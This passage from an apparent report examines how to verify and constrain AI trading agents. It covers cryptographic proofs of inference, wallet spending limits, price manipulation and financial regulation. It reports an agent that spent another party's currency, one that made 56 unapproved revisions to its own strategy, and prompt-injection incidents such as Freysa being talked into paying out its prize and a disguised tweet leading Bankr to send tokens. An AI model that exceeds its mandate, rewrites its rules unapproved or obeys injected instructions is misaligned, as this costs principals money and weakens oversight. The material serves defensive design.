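The calculation has to be exact, but ordinary inference rounds after each step, so the order of the steps can change the result. With standard 64-bit floating-point numbers, adding 1 to 10¹⁶ and then subtracting 10¹⁶ gives 0, while subtracting 10¹⁶ before adding the 1 gives 1. The order of additions varies with the software and with how requests are grouped, and one changed word can alter everything the model writes after it. Provable systems therefore replace the model with a version that uses only whole numbers and fixed rounding rules.

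Solberg's proofs also do their arithmetic modulo a prime of about two billion, so numbers wrap around to zero when they reach it. A wrong calculation could pass if its result differed from the right one by exactly that prime. Sable rules this out by also proving that the quantities stay small enough not to wrap.

### The largest models proved by late 2026

In December 2025 Grigor and colleagues thought that such proofs could handle nothing much larger than GPT-2, a language model from 2019. That was already too pessimistic, since a system called zkLLM had proved models with up to 13 billion parameters in under 15 minutes in 2024. By November 2026, researchers had proved inference by a model with 400 billion:

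| System | Model | Amount proved | Time to prove |
|---|---|---|---|
| zkLLM | Llama-2-7B | One inference | 388 seconds |
| Sable | Qwen2.5-32B | 4,096 tokens | 92.5 seconds |
| Sable | Qwen2.5-32B | 16,384 tokens | 398 seconds |
| FlashProve | Llama 4 Maverick, 400 billion parameters | 1,024 tokens | About 9 seconds per request, in batches of 24 |

The first figure comes from *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026), which also tests a much faster method. The provider commits to the intermediate values of a computation and reveals only those along one path through the network. Checking takes 12 milliseconds, compared with 2.4 seconds for zkLLM, but the guarantee rests on weaker assumptions.

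Anthropic and its collaborators built FlashProve, which holds the record for size with Llama 4 Maverick, a mixture-of-experts model that uses only part of its network, about 16 billion parameters, for each token. According to Infobae's *Anthropic creó un sistema que permite comprobar qué modelo de IA escribió* (2026), an earlier system took 14.3 hours to prove 1,000 tokens from the same model. FlashProve proves about 110 tokens a second on one high-end graphics processor, more than 5,000 times as fast. It works in batches, though, and a batch of 24 requests takes nearly four minutes.

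Help Net Security's *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (2026) reports that each proof is about 19 megabytes and takes 21 seconds to check on a single processor thread. Preparing the model takes 39 minutes and covers about 16 million requests. Proving needs 72 to 94 times as much graphics-processor time as running the model normally.

Sable's proofs are larger, at 135 mebibytes for 4,096 tokens, and take 41 to 50 times as long as the inference. They also aren't zero-knowledge. Each leaks a little information about the model's weights, and Solberg calculates that about 19,000 proofs would reveal the weights completely. An agent requesting a decision every two and a half minutes would generate that many in 33 days. The leak doesn't matter for an open model, whose weights anyone can download.

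Sable proves every token of a reply, the random choices and the point at which the model stopped. FlashProve checks one token per request by default. It can check a whole reply, but its standard is then looser than requiring each token to be the model's first choice. Solberg, whose system competes with FlashProve, points out that it accepts a truncated reply as a valid shorter one. If an agent wrote "move $400,000 to the dollar pool, but only if volatility passes 100%", a host could remove the condition by cutting the sentence at the comma.

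A proof also applies only to the whole-number version of the model. Ticong reports in *Anthropic Wants to Prove Which AI Model Is Actually Answering You* that none of 192 replies from ordinary inference matched the whole-number version's first choice at every token. This is unsurprising because, as Solberg notes, the ordinary and whole-number versions of Llama 4 Maverick disagree at 7% to 9% of positions on two sets of test text. If the disagreements were independent, a 100-token reply would match completely less than once in 1,000 attempts.

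A principal who wants provable decisions therefore has to run the whole-number version of the model and test how it trades. The Qwen3 models that Solberg tested lost less than two percentage points on general knowledge and arithmetic benchmarks when converted. Those benchmarks don't cover trading, where one different word can send the deposit to the other pool.

In *FlashProve-Next*, Song (2026) tries to prove replies from ordinary inference without changing how providers run their models. The method is still slow, taking 450 seconds to produce a proof for a model with 0.6 billion parameters. Song has also not finished the argument that this version keeps secrets hidden.

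### Choosing a method for the $1 million agent

The methods differ most in whom the principal has to trust:

| Method | Whom or what to trust | Cost compared with an unchecked run |
|---|---|---|
| Web Proof | The notary and the model's provider | 1.2 to 1.8 times the delay at first, 1.9 to 7.9 times by the 32nd message |
| TEE proxy | The chip's maker, the isolated area and the provider | Up to 1.2 times the delay |
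| Model inside a TEE | The chip's maker and the isolated area | Up to about 1.3 times |
| Re-execution by a group | Most of the group | One full run per member |
| Re-execution on challenge | At least one alert challenger | Almost nothing unless somebody objects |
| Zero-knowledge or similar proof | The cryptography and the checking program | 41 to 94 times the computing time |

The last method gives the strongest guarantee. It costs many times as much as inference, but inference is cheap. Solberg puts a proof for 4,096 tokens at 6.4 cents. An agent that made one decision an hour would spend about $560 a year on proofs, or 0.06% of $1 million in capital. If it decided every two and a half minutes, as the models in Alpha Arena did, it would spend about $13,500, or 1.3% of the capital. That is more than the one percentage point by which the ETH pool beats the dollar pool at 80% volatility.

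Access is a bigger obstacle than price. Only someone who holds the weights can produce the proof, and Ticong found no announced plan to add FlashProve to Anthropic's commercial services. FlashProve also handles at most 1,024 tokens, which leaves little room for prices, pool data and an account history. A principal who insists on Claude can get a Web Proof of what Anthropic's server replied. If the principal accepts an open model such as Qwen, the computation itself can be proved, but the prices it reads still require a notary or TEE.

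Proofs still depend on ordinary programming. FlashProve's developers used Lean, a computer tool for checking mathematical arguments, to prove that the protocol is sound. But Help Net Security reports that the developers don't guarantee that their paper, the Lean version and the working code all match.

### What a valid proof leaves open

A host can cheat without forging anything by choosing which outputs to reveal. Suppose the host wants the money in the ETH pool, and the agent would recommend that pool 20% of the time under current conditions. If the host asks ten times, there is an 89% chance (1 − 0.8¹⁰) that at least one reply recommends the ETH pool. The host can then submit that reply with a valid proof and delete the others.

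Sable makes it harder for a host to rerun an agent until it gets a reply it prefers. It derives the random seed from a number that the client supplies, so the same prompt always produces the same reply. The host could still wait until prices change slightly and ask again with a new prompt. A principal can limit such retries by fixing the times at which the agent decides and treating a missing proof as a failure. VET can't force a host to deliver anything, so an outage and a deliberate omission look the same.

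VET also doesn't check whether a proof is recent, as Grigor and colleagues acknowledge. A host could save the proof of a decision to leave the ETH pool during a volatile week in March and present it again in June. To prevent this, Grigor and colleagues suggest adding timestamps or a public source of random numbers. If each request had to contain a number published a minute earlier, a proof from March would fail in June because it would lack a recent number.

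The host also sees each decision before it reaches the market, so it can trade ahead of the agent, as bots do on Ethereum. The principal would then overpay even though the trade is authentic.

Provenance also cannot establish that the information was true or the decision sensible. A signed record from CoinGecko proves only that the website reported a price, which may be wrong. A proof would have confirmed that Kimi K2.5 made its accidental football bet and that GPT-4 wrote its false reports to its manager.

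### When the agent changes itself

VeriTrade's identity document names a dated version of Claude Haiku 4.5. If the operator switches to a newer model, the document and its hash change, so the agent becomes a new one with a new ID, even if it trades exactly as before. The same happens if the notary replaces its key. Retraining an open model also changes the fingerprint of its weights, and FlashProve would need another 39 minutes of preparation before it could prove anything about the new version.

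An agent can change its behaviour substantially without changing its ID. Suppose it writes in its memory, "leave the ETH pool when volatility passes 90%, not 100%", and the next morning its code includes that note in the prompt. The model, tools and code are still as declared, so every proof is valid. VeriTrade's identity document has no field for memory, and the host can use a Web Proof's privacy feature to hide the part of the prompt that contains the note. AllPath's agent saves its lessons as notes like this one.

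Whether a revision changes the agent's ID therefore depends on where the developer stores it. If the 90% threshold is in the code that writes the agent's requests, changing it alters a fingerprint in the identity document and creates a new agent. If the threshold is in a notes file, changing it leaves the ID the same. A developer who wants to keep an agent's reputation has a reason to put as much of the strategy as possible in the notes.

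The principal could require each trace to include a hash of the agent's memory and of the previous trace. A checker could then see when the memory had changed without reading it, and the host couldn't quietly restore an older version. But the hash wouldn't show whether the change was a corrected spelling or a new trading rule. Giving the agent a new ID after every change isn't practical. AllPath's 56 unapproved revisions in five weeks would have produced IDs that lasted less than a day on average, too short a time to build a track record. It would be more useful to keep one ID for the agent, number its versions, and have somebody test the changes that matter.

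### Weaknesses in the underlying cryptography

On 5 December 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic announced that researchers testing their unreleased models had separately found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies did not name the algorithms and are not publishing their methods. They said the weaknesses pose no immediate threat to the public. The weaknesses do not affect the post-quantum standards from NIST, the US standards agency, which are designed to resist quantum computers. Both companies plan to move their own systems to those standards in the first half of 2027.

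Outsiders can't yet tell which provenance proofs this affects, if any. VeriTrade's notary and its TEE both sign with ECDSA, a common method based on elliptic curves. zkLLM's proofs use elliptic curves in a different way, while Sable and FlashProve rely mainly on hash functions. One of NIST's post-quantum standards is also built from hash functions, which is mildly reassuring about Sable and FlashProve, but it uses different hash functions from theirs.

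If ECDSA is one of the weak algorithms, an attacker could forge the notary's signature and invent whole conversations with Claude. But ordinary Ethereum accounts also use ECDSA, so the attacker could take the $1 million directly, which would be a more serious problem.

Replacing the signatures would also change the agents' IDs. The notary's key is part of the identity document, so moving VeriTrade to a post-quantum signature would give it a new ID. To transfer its record to the new ID, the operator would need a statement linking the two IDs, signed while people still trusted the old key.

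## Enforcing limits on what an agent can do with funds

A limit on the account can stop a bad trade, which a provenance proof can't do. The agent can propose any trade, and ordinary code rejects those that break the mandate. The principal doesn't need to know why the agent proposed a trade, and the limit still applies after the agent revises itself. AllPath's agent, for example, could rewrite its buying rules but not the caps on its order size.

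This works only if every order has to pass through the code, as Knight Capital's orders did not.

### Four places to put the code

A broker can run pre-trade checks, which an order must pass before the broker sends it to the market. The law requires some of these checks, and some platforms let customers add their own. Boston 25 News' *What happens to your money* compares five American platforms that opened to trading agents in 2026. Coinbase lets customers cap an agent's capital and the size of each trade. Robinhood gives the agent a separately funded account, so an agent that can't borrow can lose only the money in that account. Webull connects the agent to the customer's main account.

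On a blockchain, the wallet, which holds the keys that sign transactions, can enforce the limits. Circle sells a wallet for agents with spending caps per transaction, day, week and month, and the owner confirms any change with an emailed code. The caps count only USDC and EURC, a token that tracks the euro, so they wouldn't limit a sale of ETH. They also don't cover old allowances, which let another contract take tokens from the wallet. *Introducing Agentic Wallets* (Reppel and Nickerson, 2026) describes a Coinbase wallet that keeps its keys away from the language model, so nobody can talk the model into revealing them.

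A principal can also give the agent a session key, a temporary key that signs only certain kinds of transaction and then expires. As *Autonomous Agents on Blockchains* explains, the principal can cancel the key without moving the funds. The account's code might restrict the key to listed contracts, to $100 a day or to one action every 24 hours. Anyone who stole the key would get only those powers.

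The strictest arrangement puts the money in a smart contract that accepts only listed actions. Gnosis Guild makes a module that checks the contract and function each transaction calls and the values it supplies. ENS, the organisation behind Ethereum's naming system, uses the module to let an outside firm manage its investments without handing over the funds. Changing the list requires a formal proposal. One by coltron.eth, *Endowment permissions to karpatkey*, adds permission to trade two more tokens and removes permissions the firm no longer needs.

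The closest real parallel to the agent with $1 million is on Morpho, a lending service on Ethereum. Morpho describes vaults in which a person or bot moves deposits between lending markets, but only within limits set by someone else. The investment manager kpk runs two automated agents in such vaults, one to move money between markets and another to watch for problems.

A contract could also require a provenance proof. One contributor to *Key Management for Autonomous AI Agents with Crypto Wallets* suggests a wallet that executes a transaction only if it comes with a proof that the declared program produced it.

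All these limits apply to an account rather than to the agent. *An OpenAI agent questioned whether stealing crypto was ethical* (Tom's Guide) describes an agent that couldn't get test currency of its own and spent somebody else's. A cap on the agent's own wallet would not have prevented this.

### The mandate as six rules

The mandate for the $1 million was to maximise the return from two pools without ever falling more than 10% below the peak. A principal could turn it into these rules:

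| Name | Rule | What the code needs |
|---|---|---|
| Venue | The agent may only swap, deposit and withdraw, only in the two pools, and everything it receives stays in the principal's account | The order |
| Size | No swap may exceed $15,000 | The order and current prices |
| Cost | No action may cost more than 1% of the amount it moves | The result and current prices |
| Exposure | No order may take ETH and the ETH pool above half the account | Balances and current prices |
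| Budget | Those costs may not exceed $5,000 in any 30 days | A record of past actions |
| Drawdown | Once the account is 8% below its peak, the agent may only leave the ETH pool and sell ETH | A record of the account's value |

An action's cost here means the fall in the account's value, measured at outside prices, that the action itself causes. A thief who took complete control of the agent could make it trade badly but not send the money elsewhere, and the bad trades could cost at most $5,000 a month. This limit assumes that the prices are right and the pools are not fraudulent.

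The cost rule has to cover deposits as well as swaps. Suppose a bot has pushed the pool's ETH price down to 2,000 USDC while ETH trades at 3,000 elsewhere. A $500,000 deposit made at that moment will be worth about $490,000, before fees, once arbitrageurs correct the price.

The drawdown rule can't guarantee the 10% cap, because the account can lose money when the market falls even if the code blocks every new order. With half the account in the ETH pool, ETH has to fall 29% to trigger the rule. A further fall of 9% would breach the cap, and at 80% volatility ETH typically moves about 4% in a day. If the agent took several days to withdraw from the pool, the account might well breach the cap first.

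None of the six rules covers the instruction to maximise the return, so an agent that kept everything in the dollar pool forever would obey them all.

### Small losses that add up

Slippage is the difference between the price a trader expects and the price they get. A limit of 1% per trade sounds strict. But if an agent trades its whole balance 100 times and loses 1% each time, the share of its money that remains is

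0.99¹⁰⁰ = 0.366

The agent has lost 63% without breaking the rule. Its loss passes 10% on the eleventh trade.

Capping each swap at $15,000 reduces the loss to $150 a swap. An agent that trades every two and a half minutes would still lose $86,400 a day without the monthly budget, which would stop it after 33 swaps.

In *Proof-Gated Signing*, Ghosh (2026) tested a similar budget on a simulated blockchain. Ghosh built a guard that checks an agent's transactions before signing them, then attacked it with a dishonest pool. The pool took about 1.8% of each swap, less than the guard's limit of roughly 3%. In nine of ten versions of the attack, the swaps stayed within that limit and only a $5,000 budget stopped them, after the attacker had taken between $4,530 and $4,760. Ghosh's budget resets each session, so a patient attacker could take more in later sessions. A budget over any 30 days is harder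 to reset, but it still allows losses of about $60,000 a year, or 6% of the account. The principal therefore has to review the costs now and then, even if no rule has been triggered.

### Between the check and the trade

A trade can go wrong even after a wallet has simulated it, found the price fair and signed it. Before the blockchain executes the trade, a bot may move the pool's price or a contract's owner may replace the contract's code. Ghosh's guard deals with this by attaching conditions to the trade.

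Suppose the agent wants to sell 5 ETH to the pool of 1,000 ETH and 3,000,000 USDC. With Ghosh's settings, the guard would work like this:

1. It simulates the sale, which brings in about 14,881 USDC after the 0.3% fee.
2. It sets the worst result it will accept. The wallet may give up no more than 5 ETH and must receive at least 14,732 USDC, which is 1% less than in the simulation.
3. It proves that this result satisfies the policy at every price within 0.5% of the reference price. In the worst case, ETH is worth $3,015 and USDC $0.995, so the loss is $417. The policy allows 3% plus $25, or $477.
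4. It signs the trade and the conditions together. The wallet's contract makes the trade, compares the balances before and after, and cancels everything if a condition fails.

Any better result also satisfies the policy, because receiving more USDC reduces the loss. If a bot first pushed the price down to 2,000 USDC, the sale would bring in only about 9,930 USDC, and the wallet would cancel it.

In Ghosh's tests, the guard prevented 131 of 140 attacks. Fifty of them changed something between the check and the trade, and none of these made the attacker any money. The same guard without the attached conditions missed all 50. Ghosh designed both the guard and the attacks, so the totals are weak evidence of how often the guard would succeed in real use. Comparing the guard with and without the conditions is more useful, because it shows that checking before signing isn't enough.

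Ghosh also had Claude Opus 5.5 review transactions in place of the guard. On a subset of the tests, Claude stopped 58% of attacks, while the guard stopped 93%. Claude detected some risky orders, such as large swaps with no minimum price, before anybody had exploited them. But simulation results could mislead it. In one attack, a pool's owner replaced the pool's code after the check. Claude rejected three of five such trades when given only the transactions, but none when also given the simulations, which had run before the code changed and looked harmless.

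### What formal verification proves

Formal verification proves mathematically that a contract's logic meets a specification written in advance, as *Formal verification of smart contracts* explains. Unlike testing, which covers only the cases somebody tries, the proof covers every case. For the $1 million agent, a principal might want a proof that no sequence of calls from the agent's key can send money outside the two pools.

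Morpho has published proofs of this kind for an earlier version of its vaults. One shows that only an account with the guardian's role can cancel a pending change. Another shows that every change that could increase depositors' risk must wait through a delay, which gives them time to react. Lengthening the delay takes effect immediately because it doesn't increase their risk. Morpho also proved that nobody can block certain emergency actions. A checking program confirmed the first two results in seconds or minutes.

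Such a proof depends on the specification. The mathematics in Ghosh's first draft was sound, but an independent audit found that the guard counted the amount the agent meant to pay instead of the amount the recipient received. With a token that takes a fee on each transfer, an attacker could collect part of the payment while the guard recorded no loss.

The proof also takes prices as given. It can show that the contract rejects any swap costing more than 1% at the reported price, but not that the reported price is correct. Similarly, the proof in *Lido V3 Vault Solvency Guarantee* covers the formula for how much ETH a vault must lock up, but not whether the vault always holds that much.

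Finally, a proof applies to only one version of the code. Nobody can change a Uniswap v2 pool's code, so a proof about the ETH pool would remain valid. If the dollar pool's owner can upgrade its contract, a proof about the old code doesn't apply to the new code. The principal could choose pools that nobody can upgrade, or have the wallet check its balances after each trade, as Ghosh's does. Checking balances protects each trade, but not money already deposited in a pool whose owner later replaces the code.

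### A correct rule with a wrong price

Suppose the wallet takes its price of ETH from the ETH pool because that price is easy to read. An attacker sells about 225 ETH to the pool and pushes the price from 3,000 to 2,000 USDC. The agent then sells 5 ETH and receives about 9,930 USDC. The code values the ETH at $10,000 and records a cost of $70, or 0.7%, so it allows the sale. The real cost is about $5,070, or 34%. The monthly budget also fails to catch the loss, because it adds up the same false costs.

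The code has followed its rule exactly. The remedy is to use prices that are harder to move, such as the median of several outside sources, which stays close to the true price as long as most of those sources do. Ghosh's proof assumes that the true price is within 0.5% of the reference price.

Slow manipulation is harder to catch. *SoK* (Mao, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a review of security in agent commerce, describes attackers who distort a price feed slightly over a long period. Each trade looks normal, but the portfolio drifts towards what the attacker wants. Mao and colleagues conclude that somebody has to monitor positions over days or weeks, because checking each trade will miss the drift.

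A false price can also stop good trades. If the feed wrongly reported that ETH had halved, the account would appear to be 15% below its peak, and the drawdown rule would only allow the agent to withdraw from the ETH pool and sell ETH.

### When a limit blocks the exit

A limit can do harm even when every price is right. Suppose the agent withdraws its deposit from the ETH pool after ETH has fallen 29%. It receives about $210,000 of ETH, which it has to sell in 14 swaps. Each full-sized swap costs about $133 if arbitrageurs restore the price between swaps, so the whole exit costs about $1,900.

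But if ordinary trading has already used $4,500 of the month's $5,000 budget, the code allows three swaps and blocks the fourth, leaving the agent with $165,000 of ETH. If ETH fell another 30%, the agent would lose $49,500 and the account would be about 13% below its peak. Enforcing the budget would have saved about $1,500 in trading costs.

Ghosh's tests suggest that such refusals are most likely in a disorderly market. In simulated sessions of harmless transactions, the guard let 183 of 200 through when arbitrageurs kept the pools close to the reference price, but only 155 without the arbitrageurs. In tests of single trades, it also refused three harmless swaps of more than $100,000 because their worst-case costs exceeded the 3% limit, even though their actual costs did not.

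The principal could set aside a second $5,000 for selling ETH to reduce risk. The agent could spend it only after the drawdown rule has fired, and the 1% limit on each swap would still apply. Routine trading could then no longer use up the money for these sales, although the most a thief controlling the agent could take in a month would rise to $10,000. Letting the agent ignore the budget for these sales would be less safe, because a thief could sell ETH cheaply and claim it was reducing risk.

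Another option is to have a person approve some actions. *AESP* (2026) proposes eight checks on every action, including its size, time and recipient. If an action fails a check, the system sends it to the owner's device for approval. This works well for an unusual payment, but less well when the market is falling and the owner may be asleep.

### What code can and cannot check

The six rules are all things that code can test. Other properties that a principal or regulator might care about are not:

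| What a check needs | Properties |
|---|---|
| The order, current balances and prices | Venue, recipient, size, slippage, share of the account in ETH |
| The account's history | Drawdown, turnover (the total amount traded), costs over a month |
| A judgment about purpose or the wider market | Manipulation, suitability for the principal, collusion, herding |

Checks that use an account's history need careful bookkeeping. If the principal withdraws $200,000 from a $1 million account, a simple program will record a 20% drawdown. If the program values the account only at midnight, it will miss a peak at noon. An agent with two accounts can spend its budget twice unless the same code checks both accounts. The system also needs a rule for who may change the settings. Spectra, which runs investment vaults on blockchains, lets only a vault's owners change its maximum drawdown, not the manager who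 invests the money.

Bookkeeping cannot determine whether an order is manipulative. A trader who places a large order and cancels it a second later may be spoofing or may have just read some news. Code could limit the share of orders that an agent cancels, but this limit would stop some honest market makers and miss a patient manipulator. Bookkeeping also cannot determine whether an investment is suitable. Keeping half the account in the ETH pool may be reasonable for a rich investor but reckless for someone buying a house next year, even though the orders are identical.

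*Agent-to-Agent Finance* (2026) therefore recommends enforcing spending caps and lists of approved addresses as close to the wallet as possible. It recommends handling questions such as whether an allowed trading partner is also appropriate outside the wallet, with records and a way to bring in a person.

Limits on individual agents cannot prevent herding, as when the ten agents sold their ETH at once. Mao and colleagues suggest market-wide safeguards, such as trading pauses, and a greater variety of models among large groups of agents.

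### Agents that gave their money away

The best-known case was a contest, not strictly a theft. In November 2024, members of the public paid to send messages to Freysa, an agent that held a prize fund and had instructions never to release it. The Block's *Human player outwits Freysa AI agent in $47,000 crypto challenge* (2024) reports that 195 players took part. The 482nd message got the agent to treat its function for sending money as one for receiving it, and the agent paid out $47,316. Willison's *0xfreysa/agent* notes that the system's instructions and code were public.

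The ban on payments was only a written instruction to the model, which could still call a function that released the whole fund. Capping each payment or requiring a person to approve large ones would have protected the money, but either would also have spoiled the game.

AIXBT, an agent that comments on crypto markets, lost 55.5 ETH on 18 March 2025, worth about $106,200 according to the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1003*. The attacker reportedly got into the agent's control panel and queued two instructions to send the money. The agent's maintainer denied that anybody had manipulated the AI. The Block's *AI crypto bot AIXBT lost $100,000 worth of ETH* (2025) suggested that social media posts might have played a part, and noted that no detailed technical account was available.

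In either case, the wallet let the agent send a large sum to a stranger. A list of approved recipients would have stopped the transfer, and a daily cap would have reduced it, if the attacker couldn't change them from the same control panel. The wallet company Cobo fixes an agent's spending limits when its mandate begins, which gives some protection against such changes.

According to CryptoSlate's *Grok’s crypto wallet was just exploited by a tweet*, somebody posted a disguised payment instruction on X in May 2026, and the chatbot Grok translated it in a public reply. A payment bot called Bankr treated the reply as a command and sent tokens worth $155,000 to $200,000 from a wallet linked to Grok's account. Bankr's developer said 80% of the money came back. An earlier version of the bot ignored Grok's replies to prevent this, but the developers lost that protection when they rewrote the software.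 CryptoSlate lists approved recipients, spending limits and human confirmation among the controls that would have changed the outcome.

Limits also protect against an agent's own mistakes. In February 2026, an agent called Lobstar Wilde tried to send a stranger a small tip but sent everything it had, which it reported as about $250,000. Its builder had told it to make no mistakes, but an enforced cap of $100 per payment would have blocked the transfer.

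Mao and colleagues reviewed 142 papers, protocol documents and incident reports and identified 12 ways a failure in one part of an agent's system can cause damage in another. They consider the risks most immediate where public text, an outside tool or a software component can lead directly to an authorised payment, as Grok's reply did. None of the eight protocols and interfaces they compared covers every kind of risk. They recommend keeping the keys away from the model, checking orders with separate code and tracking losses that build up slowly. They add that an agent managing a portfolio can often tolerate stricter and slower checks than one making quick trades.

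## Legal responsibility and the identification of agents

A wallet that blocks transfers to strangers protects the principal's money, but it doesn't determine who is legally responsible when an allowed trade harms somebody else. Courts can't fine or imprison a program, so financial law places duties on the people and firms around it. Most of those duties predate language-model agents.

### The US market-access rule

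Rule 15c3-5, which American regulators adopted in 2010, covers brokers that trade directly on a securities exchange or give customers access to one, as the SEC's *Risk management controls for brokers or dealers with market access* (2010) explains. Under the text in the Code of Federal Regulations (2011), a broker's controls must stop several kinds of order before they reach the market:

- orders that would take a customer or the broker past a preset credit or capital limit
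- orders with a price or size that suggests a mistake, and apparent duplicates
- orders in securities that the customer may not trade
- orders from people or accounts that the broker has not approved

The broker must keep its financial controls under its "direct and exclusive control". A customer's own checks, however good, can't replace these controls, and neither can limits that an agent is free to edit. The broker must review the system at least once a year, and its chief executive must certify that it complies.

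The rule limits the broker's exposure but doesn't cap the customer's losses. If the agent with $1 million bought shares with its own money, the broker might set the limit at $1 million. The agent could then lose most of the account on badly priced trades without reaching that limit. A principal who wants a drawdown cap has to arrange it separately.

FINRA's *Market Access Rule*, guidance from the body that supervises US brokers, also points to a requirement that staff register if they help design, develop or significantly modify trading algorithms. An agent that rewrites its own strategy may significantly modify an algorithm without any member of staff writing the change. The sensible reading is that whoever gave the agent this power should register, but the requirement dates from 2016, when programmers made these changes.

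### What European law requires of an algorithm

MiFID II, the EU's main law on investment markets, has applied since January 2018. It defines algorithmic trading as trading in which a computer determines details of an order, such as its timing, price or quantity, with little or no human intervention. This definition covers both language-model agents and programs that follow fixed rules.

A technical standard, Delegated Regulation 2017/589, sets out what an investment firm must do with such a program. The firm must test it before first use and before any substantial update, and a person chosen by senior management must authorise the release. The firm must then start with cautious limits on the program's orders, positions and trading venues. While the program runs, the firm must reject orders outside its limits on price, value and volume, and staff must get alerts within five seconds of a problem.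 Knight Capital made about 1,500 trades a second, so an alert at the five-second limit would have come after some 7,000 trades. The firm also needs a way to cancel all its outstanding orders at once ("kill functionality").

Europe's record-keeping rules are also stricter. A firm must be able to tell which algorithm, and which trader or client, was responsible for each order. In its transaction reports, it gives regulators one code for the algorithm that made the investment decision and another for the algorithm that executed it. The firm assigns these codes itself, but each must be unique to one set of software code or one trading strategy, and the firm can't later reuse it for another.

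A regulator can therefore collect every reported trade by one algorithm, but has to ask the firm what the algorithm was on a given day. That is harder to establish when an agent revises itself. Replacing the agent's language model is surely a substantial update, but a firm might not count a note in the agent's memory as one, even though the note could change its trades just as much. If every such note did count, AllPath's agent would have needed a person to authorise each of the 56 revisions it made on its own.

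Neither the American rule nor the European standard was written for the two liquidity pools. Both cover securities or other financial instruments. Ordinary ETH is neither, and a pool has no broker. MiCA, the EU's separate law on crypto-assets, requires a licence for firms that manage crypto portfolios for clients, but not for people who run an agent with their own money.

### India's registered algorithms

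India has gone furthest in identifying the programs that ordinary investors use. SEBI's *Safer participation of retail investors in Algorithmic trading* (2025), a circular from the country's securities regulator, requires brokers to get an exchange's approval for each algorithm they offer and for each change to it. Every algorithmic order carries an identifier issued by the exchange, which can halt all orders with a given identifier. An outside vendor acts on the broker's behalf, so customers take their complaints to the broker.

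The circular was due to take effect in August 2025. Many brokers weren't ready, and SEBI (2025) eventually gave all brokers until 1 April 2026.

SEBI calls an algorithm a "white box" if its users can see, understand and replicate its rules, and a "black box" if they can't. The provider of a black box must register as a research analyst, keep a detailed research report on the algorithm, and register the algorithm again whenever its logic changes.

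A language-model agent looks like a black box even if its operator publishes the code and the prompt. Tran and Yu found that language models often answer identical requests differently, so a user could follow the same instructions and get different trades. The duty to register again would also be hard to meet. Most of AllPath's unapproved revisions changed its trading rules, and each change would arguably have made it a new algorithm that needed a new report.

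Most home-made agents don't have to be registered in India. An investor who writes an algorithm must register it only if it sends orders faster than a set rate, which the country's exchanges put at 10 a second. (The investor may share a registered algorithm only with a spouse, dependent children and dependent parents.) An agent that makes one trade every two and a half minutes is 1,500 times slower than the threshold. The threshold makes sense as a guard against a program that floods an exchange with orders, but it does little about thousands of slow agents that read the same headline and sell.

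### Regulation AT and the fight over source code

In November 2015 the CFTC, which regulates American futures markets, proposed Regulation Automated Trading, or Regulation AT. Most of the rules concerned registration, testing and pre-trade checks. The disputed provision required trading firms to keep a repository of their source code and open it to the CFTC or the Department of Justice on request, as they would ordinary business records.

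Firms objected that their source code was their most valuable secret. Officials normally need a subpoena, which the owner can contest, to obtain such material. Commissioner Christopher Giancarlo, the proposal's main opponent inside the agency, also doubted that the government could keep the code safe from hackers. A thief could use a firm's code to copy its strategy or trade against it.

In November 2016 the CFTC proposed a compromise: its staff could obtain the code only with a subpoena or a special request that the commissioners had approved by a vote. Opponents replied that a vote by the agency that wants the code is a poor substitute for a subpoena. The CFTC withdrew the proposal in 2020 and instead adopted a short set of principles, which require exchanges to prevent, detect and limit disruptions from electronic trading but largely let them choose the methods.

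The objections about secrecy were reasonable, but a more basic problem is that a learned policy's source code may not contain its strategy.

The simulated traders in Dou and colleagues' study ran the same learning code in quiet and noisy markets, but learned to punish rivals only in the quiet ones. The difference was in their tables of estimates, which an inspector would have struggled to interpret without running the programs.

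The operator's code for a language-model agent would show which tools the agent can use, what goes into its prompt and which limits apply. This information is useful; at Knight Capital, an inspector with the code and a list of what was on each server could have found the fault. But a language-model agent's decisions come from the model's weights, which the operator often doesn't have, and from notes that change overnight.

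An official examining such an agent would need the exact model version, the instructions and memory at the time of the trade, the data the agent received, and permission to run copies of it under altered conditions. This would be a bigger demand than the one that caused Regulation AT to fail. The official would also learn more, because they could change one fact and see whether the agent still made the trade.

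### Who must register, and who is responsible

CFTC chairman Michael Selig reopened the matter in October 2026 by asking who must register when an agent trades, who is liable for what it does, and whether regulators need a "know-your-agent" rule, like the know-your-customer checks that banks make.

The registration question is difficult because American law regulates activities that used to require a person. Somebody who is paid to advise others on trading futures is generally a commodity trading advisor and may have to register. A company that sells an agent for trading futures could be giving advice or selling a tool, like a spreadsheet formula. The case that it is giving advice gets stronger as the agent makes more of the decisions. FindKnowDo's *CFTC Chair Details Plan to "Future Proof" Derivatives Markets* reports that Selig directed staff to address a related question, whether developers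 trigger registration requirements by writing software that never holds customers' money.

AI rules seem to be on the way. In May 2026 Selig said that the CFTC might regulate how exchanges and other regulated entities use AI (Corso, 2026, *CFTC's Selig Says AI Regulations May Be On The Horizon*). The trade publication Risk.net later ran the headline *AI governance rules coming soon, says CFTC chair*.

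British regulators have mostly settled that the firm remains responsible. The Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) asked Sheldon Mills to study how AI could change consumer finance by 2030. In *The Mills Review*, Mills (2026) found the existing framework sound. Under its Senior Managers Regime, named executives are personally accountable for parts of a firm's business, and no firm that contributed to the review wanted to change that. Mills did warn that responsibility becomes harder to trace as models change and firms rely on outside suppliers and agents. JD Supra's *FCA Studying Impact of AI On Financial Services* notes that the review did not cover wholesale markets, where institutions trade with one another.

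In October 2026 the UK's competition, finance, data-protection and communications regulators published *Protecting people and businesses in an agentic economy* (DRCF, 2026), a joint statement on how existing law applies to personal agents. According to Poultney's (2026) summary, the regulators' position is that organisations that deploy agents are still responsible for using them lawfully.

The FCA followed on 24 November with expectations for its own sector. A firm and its senior managers are responsible whether they built the AI or bought it, according to The Paypers' *FCA outlines agentic AI expectations for UK firms*. They must show that they understand how autonomous a system is, what risks it creates and which controls it needs, both in real time and under stress. Infosecurity Magazine's *Address AI Agent Risks or Face Action, FCA Warns Financial Firms* adds that managers must take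 "reasonable steps" to understand the risks, and lists fines, bans and prosecution among the penalties.

A company can't avoid these duties by calling itself a technology company, and it may need authorisation if its agent gives financial advice or makes payments. Meta launched its Muse agent in Britain that same week without the access to bank balances and investments that the American version has. Cyprus Mail's *UK financial watchdog warns tech firms over AI agents offering financial services* (2026) reports that Meta wants to add British banking services after speaking to regulators and obtaining any licences it needs.

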